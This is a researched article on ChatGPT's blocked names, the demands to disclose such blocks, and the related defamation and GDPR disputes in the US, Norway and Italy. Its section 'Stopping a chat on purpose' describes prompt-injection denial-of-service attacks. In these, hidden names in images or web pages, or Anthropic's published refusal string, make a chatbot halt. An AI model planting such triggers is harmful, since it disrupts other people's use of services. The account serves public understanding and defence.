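Zittrain compares this with the history of search engines. In 2004 an antisemitic site came first in Google's results for the word "Jew", and Google refused to change the ranking. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, supported the company because the ranking was automatic. Google and other search engines have since become much more active in choosing what to show. Zittrain describes a move from a "rights" view, in which people distrust interference with lawful results, to a "public health" view, in which they worry about what happens when people rely on bad results.

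He accepts that AI companies will intervene too, but he wants them to disclose how. Their choices can involve social and moral judgements, which he doesn't think they should make alone and in private. This matters most if nearly everyone ends up using two or three models, in which case he wants a more public process for deciding how companies shape the answers, and an independent record of what they decide.

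Zittrain's example of such a record is Lumen, a Berkman Klein Center database that records changes to Google Search after legal demands, mainly over copyright. He says it does not yet cover privacy demands because of "the complications there". Blocked names raise the same difficulty because a public list would expose people who had asked for privacy. OpenAI could avoid this by publishing only the number of names and the rules for adding them, and by privately telling each person that their name is blocked. Private notice would have helped Zittrain and Turley, who learned of their blocks from other people or from ChatGPT's errors.

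### Stopping a chat on purpose

On 1 December 2024, Zoeller warned that the name blocks could be "weaponized". Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, soon demonstrated one way to do it. According to Ars Technica, he added "David Mayer" to a picture of a maths equation, in lettering so pale it was barely legible. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user might not have understood why.

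This is a form of prompt injection, in which text placed in material that a model reads changes what the model does. Because the filter checked ChatGPT's output, Goodside's picture probably worked by getting the model to repeat the hidden name.

Ars Technica also suggested that a website owner could add a blocked name to a page to stop ChatGPT from processing it, but did not report testing this. The method might have been unreliable, because ChatGPT could summarise a page without mentioning the name.

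An attacker could have used either method only to interrupt the service, which security researchers call denial of service, and not to access a user's data. Programs that used OpenAI's models through the API were not vulnerable to this attack.

There is no known case of anyone using a blocked name against unsuspecting ChatGPT users. But people later stopped Claude, the chatbot made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, with a long, meaningless string that made it refuse to continue. Anthropic had published the string. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* explains that it let developers test whether their programs could handle a refusal in the middle of a reply.

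In *Blocking Claude*, the blogger Aphyr describes adding the string to every page of a blog out of frustration with AI-generated spam. When Aphyr asked Claude about a page, the chat paused with a message that safety filters had flagged it. The string worked only in some parts of a page, and Claude sometimes read an older stored copy without it. Despite these limits, the method closely resembled what Ars Technica had proposed for ChatGPT.

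*The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a post on a blog purportedly written by an AI agent running on Claude, describes a more hostile use. Someone reportedly put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, with a comment about testing "the claude killswitch". After that, every scheduled session that opened the page ended without an error message, and it took twelve hours to find the cause. The blog is the only source for this account.

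Frichette also links to a report of malware containing the string, and points out that the refusals could persist. If a program saves the conversation and resends it to Claude with each new message, Claude keeps refusing until someone removes the string. According to Frichette, Anthropic had fixed the problem by May 2026.

Nobody types Anthropic's meaningless string by accident, but a blocked name appears in class lists and news articles, so it can stop a chat even when nobody intends harm. Developers could also remove Anthropic's string from incoming text because the company had published it, whereas OpenAI had not published its list of names.

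One of Rall's readers suggested another misuse, flooding social media with claims that celebrities were about to sue OpenAI, in the hope that the company would block their names. There is no sign that anyone tried this. False rumours alone might not have worked if an employee checked ChatGPT's answers before blocking a name, as OpenAI's account to Zittrain implies.

### A cheap patch that does not scale

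The name block was still a reasonable emergency measure. OpenAI told Zittrain that it dated from early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT became unexpectedly popular. Hood's lawyers had set a short deadline. There was no dependable way to correct a model's statements about one person, but a programmer could add a name to a list in minutes.

Retraining the model could not have given the same certainty as a filter. If OpenAI had retrained it, asked it 1,000 questions about Hood and found no false accusations, up to 0.3% of its replies about him could still have contained one, by the 3/*n* rule of thumb. Zittrain agrees that only a coarse filter can reliably keep a particular word out of a chatbot's output.

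However, the filter reliably catches only the exact name, whoever it refers to. Zittrain found that ChatGPT could write his name if it included his middle initial, so a false accusation in that form would have reached the user in full. The filter would also have cut off a harmless sentence about another Brian Hood.

In his Techdirt article, Masnick accepts that name blocks may be the cheapest way to avoid nuisance legal threats, but calls them "hardly sustainable, scalable or (importantly), sensible." They are difficult to scale because each new name adds more false positives, even though software can check text against a long list of names very quickly.

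Bolton's estimate gives an idea of how fast these harms would grow as more names were blocked. If 1,000 Americans share each blocked name, 335 such names would cover 335,000 people, or 0.1% of the population. A list of 30 randomly chosen people would then contain a blocked name about 3% of the time, and a staff directory of 300 people about 26% of the time. Blocking rarer names would do less damage, but OpenAI cannot choose how common a complainant's name is.

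Masnick would rather hold users responsible if they publish a chatbot's false statements without checking them. Zittrain doubts that warnings are enough, because people rely on these answers anyway. He gives the example of the television commentator Ana Navarro-Cárdenas, who shared a list of relatives pardoned by American presidents. ChatGPT had invented one of them, "Hunter deButts", supposedly a brother-in-law of Woodrow Wilson. Masnick's rule would not have stopped her from believing the error, only made her responsible for publishing it.

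OpenAI could have reduced the harm without correcting the model, which is a harder problem. It could have kept the list but let the chat continue and told users that ChatGPT could not write a particular name. That would have spared the teacher and the job applicant some confusion, but it would also have confirmed to every user that the name was on a list.

OpenAI told Zittrain that a more refined tool was on its to-do list, but by then the patch had been in place, largely unchanged, for well over a year. A commenter on Techdirt compared the patch to Google's response when its software labelled a photograph of a Black couple "gorilla". According to the commenter, Google removed the label and years later still had no better solution.

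## 2025 and 2026: the remaining names, and whether blocking a name answers a legal claim

Cuthbertson found that ChatGPT still refused the other five names after "David Mayer" worked again. Of those five, only Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley appear in tests dated after that week.

MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that campaigns against what it regards as censorship by technology companies, ran the latest test in April 2025. It asked ChatGPT "Who is Jonathan Turley?" several times and got "I'm unable to produce a response", the same message users had seen in 2024. But ChatGPT answered a question about Nina Jankowicz, a former official and an opponent of Turley in debates over free speech, and the group took the difference as a sign of political bias.

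One comparison can't show that, because ChatGPT answered questions about almost everyone. Other conservative law professors would have made a better comparison. The group's politics matter less for the error, because it matches earlier reports word for word and any reader could have checked it at the time.

| Date | Tester | Name | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 December 2024 | Shibu and Ars Technica | All five remaining names | Error |
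| Published 17 December 2024 | Zittrain | Jonathan Zittrain | Error, except with his middle initial |
| April 2025 | Rall and one of his readers | Ted Rall | Error |
| Published 25 April 2025 | MRC Free Speech America | Jonathan Turley | Error on every reported attempt |

Rall's is the only other name with a dated report. The privacy advocate Alexander Hanff's name may also have been blocked, but there seems to be no dated test of it.

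There also seems to be no published test of any of these names from after April 2025, so it is unknown whether ChatGPT still refuses them in October 2026. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since April 2025, but that alone would not have removed a filter outside the model. The company had also told Zittrain that it planned a more refined tool, which it may have introduced without an announcement.

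Someone could easily retest the names by opening a fresh chat for each one, asking ChatGPT to repeat the name exactly, and noting the date. Each name needs its own test because OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" without unblocking the others. If ChatGPT repeated a name, the block on it would be gone, though the test wouldn't show when OpenAI had lifted it.

### What a person can ask for

OpenAI now has a request form titled "Remove my personal data from ChatGPT responses". According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, some privacy laws, including the GDPR, may allow people to keep certain information about themselves out of ChatGPT's replies. The information might be inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate, so a person can object to true statements as well as false ones.

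In its privacy policy, OpenAI has invited anyone who finds factually inaccurate information about themselves in ChatGPT's output to request "a correction or removal". ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, copied this clause on 10 March 2026 from the version for the rest of the world. According to ConductAtlas, this depends on the applicable law and on what is technically possible. The wording may have changed since, because OpenAI updated its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) on 24 August and its *US privacy policy* (2026) on 10 September.

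Neither the description of the request nor the March clause mentions blocking a name. A reader would expect OpenAI to remove a false accusation or an old address, but would have no reason to expect ChatGPT to stop mid-response whenever it reached their name.

OpenAI had explained its approach more fully to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali. The authority's decision fining the company, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), includes this explanation. In a letter of 20 November 2023, OpenAI wrote that it corrected inaccuracies where it could, for example by fine-tuning (training the model further on selected examples). If that wasn't enough, it said, it excluded the personal information from the output. At a hearing in April 2024, it described this fallback as a filter on the output.

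OpenAI said it handles deletion requests by stopping ChatGPT from returning the data in conversations and by filtering the data out of the training material for future models. Neither measure changes the model already in use.

This is the clearest known account of why OpenAI would keep a person out of ChatGPT's answers, and the company gave it before anyone asked publicly about David Mayer. It makes it more plausible that OpenAI blocked names because of accuracy complaints or deletion requests, but it doesn't link either reason to a particular name. The published decision, which the authority partly redacted, also doesn't mention a filter that ends the whole chat or affects everyone with the same name.

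Guido Scorza was one of the four board members who adopted the decision. A month later, users discovered that ChatGPT would not write his name.

The decision also contains a small clue to the name filter's origin. OpenAI told the authority that its measures to protect children from harmful output included input and output filters and "block lists", apparently in place before 30 March 2023. If so, OpenAI already had software similar to the name filter when Hood's complaint became public in April and could have added names to it quickly.

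### A defamation claim without a block

Hood and Turley complained about defamation, which harms someone when other people read a false statement about them. Blocking a name can limit further harm, but it doesn't correct what people have already read.

ChatGPT's error message did not tell users that the accusation against Hood was wrong, as a newspaper's retraction would have. A voter in Hepburn Shire who had heard that Hood went to prison could not have learned that he was the whistleblower by asking ChatGPT about him by name.

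A block may still help OpenAI defend itself. Once a lawyer has told the company in a letter that a statement is false, the company will find it harder to present a repetition as an innocent mistake. This would give OpenAI a reason to act on Hood's letter even if it expected to win in court.

The first American lawsuit over a chatbot's false statements shows how strong OpenAI's position could be. Mark Walters, the radio host whose name ChatGPT would still write in December 2024, brought the case. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), the journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit against Washington state's attorney general and asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. The summary falsely said the complaint accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun rights organisation.

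Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. She granted summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial.

Her first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about errors. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute quotes the judge as adding that ChatGPT had told Riehl it could not open the link to the complaint. Riehl also admitted he had not believed the accusation.

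The second ground was that Walters had not shown the required level of fault. In American law, a defamation plaintiff must generally show that the defendant was at least careless, and a public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. AEI says Walters's claim also had problems with damages.

OpenAI therefore defeated this claim without needing to block Walters's name. But the ruling comes from a trial court in one state, and Riehl was an unusually helpful witness for the company. OpenAI would have a harder case to defend if a user believed a false accusation and passed it on to an employer, or if someone read the accusation in an email or a news article without ChatGPT's warnings.

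The ruling would not have settled Hood's claim either, because Australian law governed it and members of the public had already told him about the accusation. OpenAI won, but the lawsuit lasted about two years, so a company might prefer to block a name even when it has a good defence.

### Hiding data and correcting it

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has filed two complaints that test whether keeping false data out of ChatGPT's replies is enough to comply.

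The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations*, OpenAI argued that it could not correct the date and could only "block" data on certain prompts. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* gives the same account. A TechCrunch report that appears on Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* (2025) page says OpenAI typically responds to such complaints by offering to block responses.

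This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's letter to the Italian authority, because the company had promised corrections only where possible. But it suggests that correcting even a single date could fall outside that promise.

A string-matching filter would be a poor remedy for a wrong birthday. If OpenAI blocked the person's name, ChatGPT could not mention that public figure at all. Blocking the date would also stop replies about everything else that happened on that day. A filter that blocked the date only when it referred to this person would have to analyse the meaning of the sentence. Even then, it would only remove the wrong date, and the person wanted it corrected.

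The second complaint, which noyb (2025) filed with the Norwegian data protection authority, was about a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint, ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the right number of sons.

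Holmen would probably have had little chance of winning a defamation case, because he had asked the question himself and there was no sign that anyone else had seen the answer. The accuracy rule applies even if no one else sees it. Holmen was also less prominent than Hood or Turley when he complained to OpenAI, and according to noyb the company sent him a template reply.

In its complaint of 20 March 2025, noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model until it produced accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on the use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine. A name block might serve as that temporary limit, at least within ChatGPT, but it could not meet the main request because ChatGPT would produce no results about him.

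OpenAI does not appear to have blocked Holmen's name. Neowin tested ChatGPT for its article *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* and got a neutral answer about people called Arve Holmen with business interests in Norway. It concluded that OpenAI had "tweaked its system". Noyb gave a simpler explanation, which was that ChatGPT had begun to search the web and no longer had to rely only on what the model had learned. Web search made the murder story less likely to return, but the model may still have been able to produce it.

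The disagreement about blocking is partly about whether false information remains in the system after a block hides it. noyb argues that it does, and that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as well as to data it shows people. OpenAI told the Garante that its model is not a database, and that data has to be considered "dematerialised" once the text containing it is split into tokens for training. If that is right, there may be no stored record to correct, and filtering the output could be a complete remedy.

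In API tests in 2024, OpenAI's models wrote the blocked names, which weakens this argument. Whatever the models' weights contain in a legal sense, the models could still produce statements about these people, and another company's product could have shown readers a false one.

OpenAI has a better argument in the word "reasonable", because the GDPR does not demand impossible corrections and a filter may have been the only measure that worked quickly and dependably in 2023. Search engines also answer requests to be forgotten by hiding a link while the page stays online. The comparison works best for someone like Scorza, if he wanted ChatGPT to stop discussing him. It works less well for a false accusation, because a search engine links to text that someone else wrote, whereas OpenAI's own model generated the accusation.

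Warnings that ChatGPT is unreliable helped OpenAI in Georgia. In Europe, such warnings serve transparency but do not release OpenAI from the duty of accuracy, according to the Garante's summary of a May 2024 report by a task force of European data protection authorities.

It is unclear whether regulators have decided either of noyb's complaints. Without a decision, the group's account of OpenAI's limits is mainly evidence of how the company handled requests in 2024. OpenAI may be better at corrections now.

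### The Italian fine

The Italian case came closer to a ruling on accuracy but did not produce one. On 20 December 2024, Italy's privacy authority announced a 15-million-euro fine, which OpenAI called "disproportionate", according to AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The authority also ordered a six-month public information campaign.

The Garante fined OpenAI for failing to notify it of the March 2023 data breach, failing to identify in time a legal basis for training its models, and giving people too little information. It also objected to the lack of age checks and to how OpenAI had carried out an earlier information campaign. None of the grounds for the fine concerned false statements or blocked names.

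The authority had originally accused OpenAI of breaching the accuracy rule too, but it left that charge out of the fine because of jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where that base is. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became its EU base for this purpose on 15 February 2024. The Italian authority considered the inaccurate output a violation that was still going on at that date, so it sent the matter to Ireland. It kept the charges for violations it regarded as already complete.

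OpenAI challenged the fine in Rome. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended it on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the authority's decision. The judge, Damiana Colla, found no legal basis for dividing the case into completed and continuing violations (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Italian proceedings were still open when OpenAI acquired its Irish base, so the authority should have transferred all of them.

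The judge did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), published the day after the ruling, said the court had overturned "the substance" of the decision. The full reasons, which became public only in May, don't support that description. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) is right that the court never considered whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. It is unclear whether the authority has appealed.

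The accuracy charge was already with the Irish regulator when the Rome court ruled, and no outcome is known. Holmen's complaint could also go to that regulator, which noyb accuses of "protection by inaction". noyb had tried to prevent this by directing the complaint against OpenAI's American company and arguing that the Dublin office mainly handled sales and had no real control over the model. The Rome court, however, treated the Irish subsidiary as OpenAI's single European establishment. Its ruling does not bind the Norwegian authority, but if that authority takes the same view, the Irish regulator would lead in deciding whether OpenAI must correct what its model produces about Holmen.
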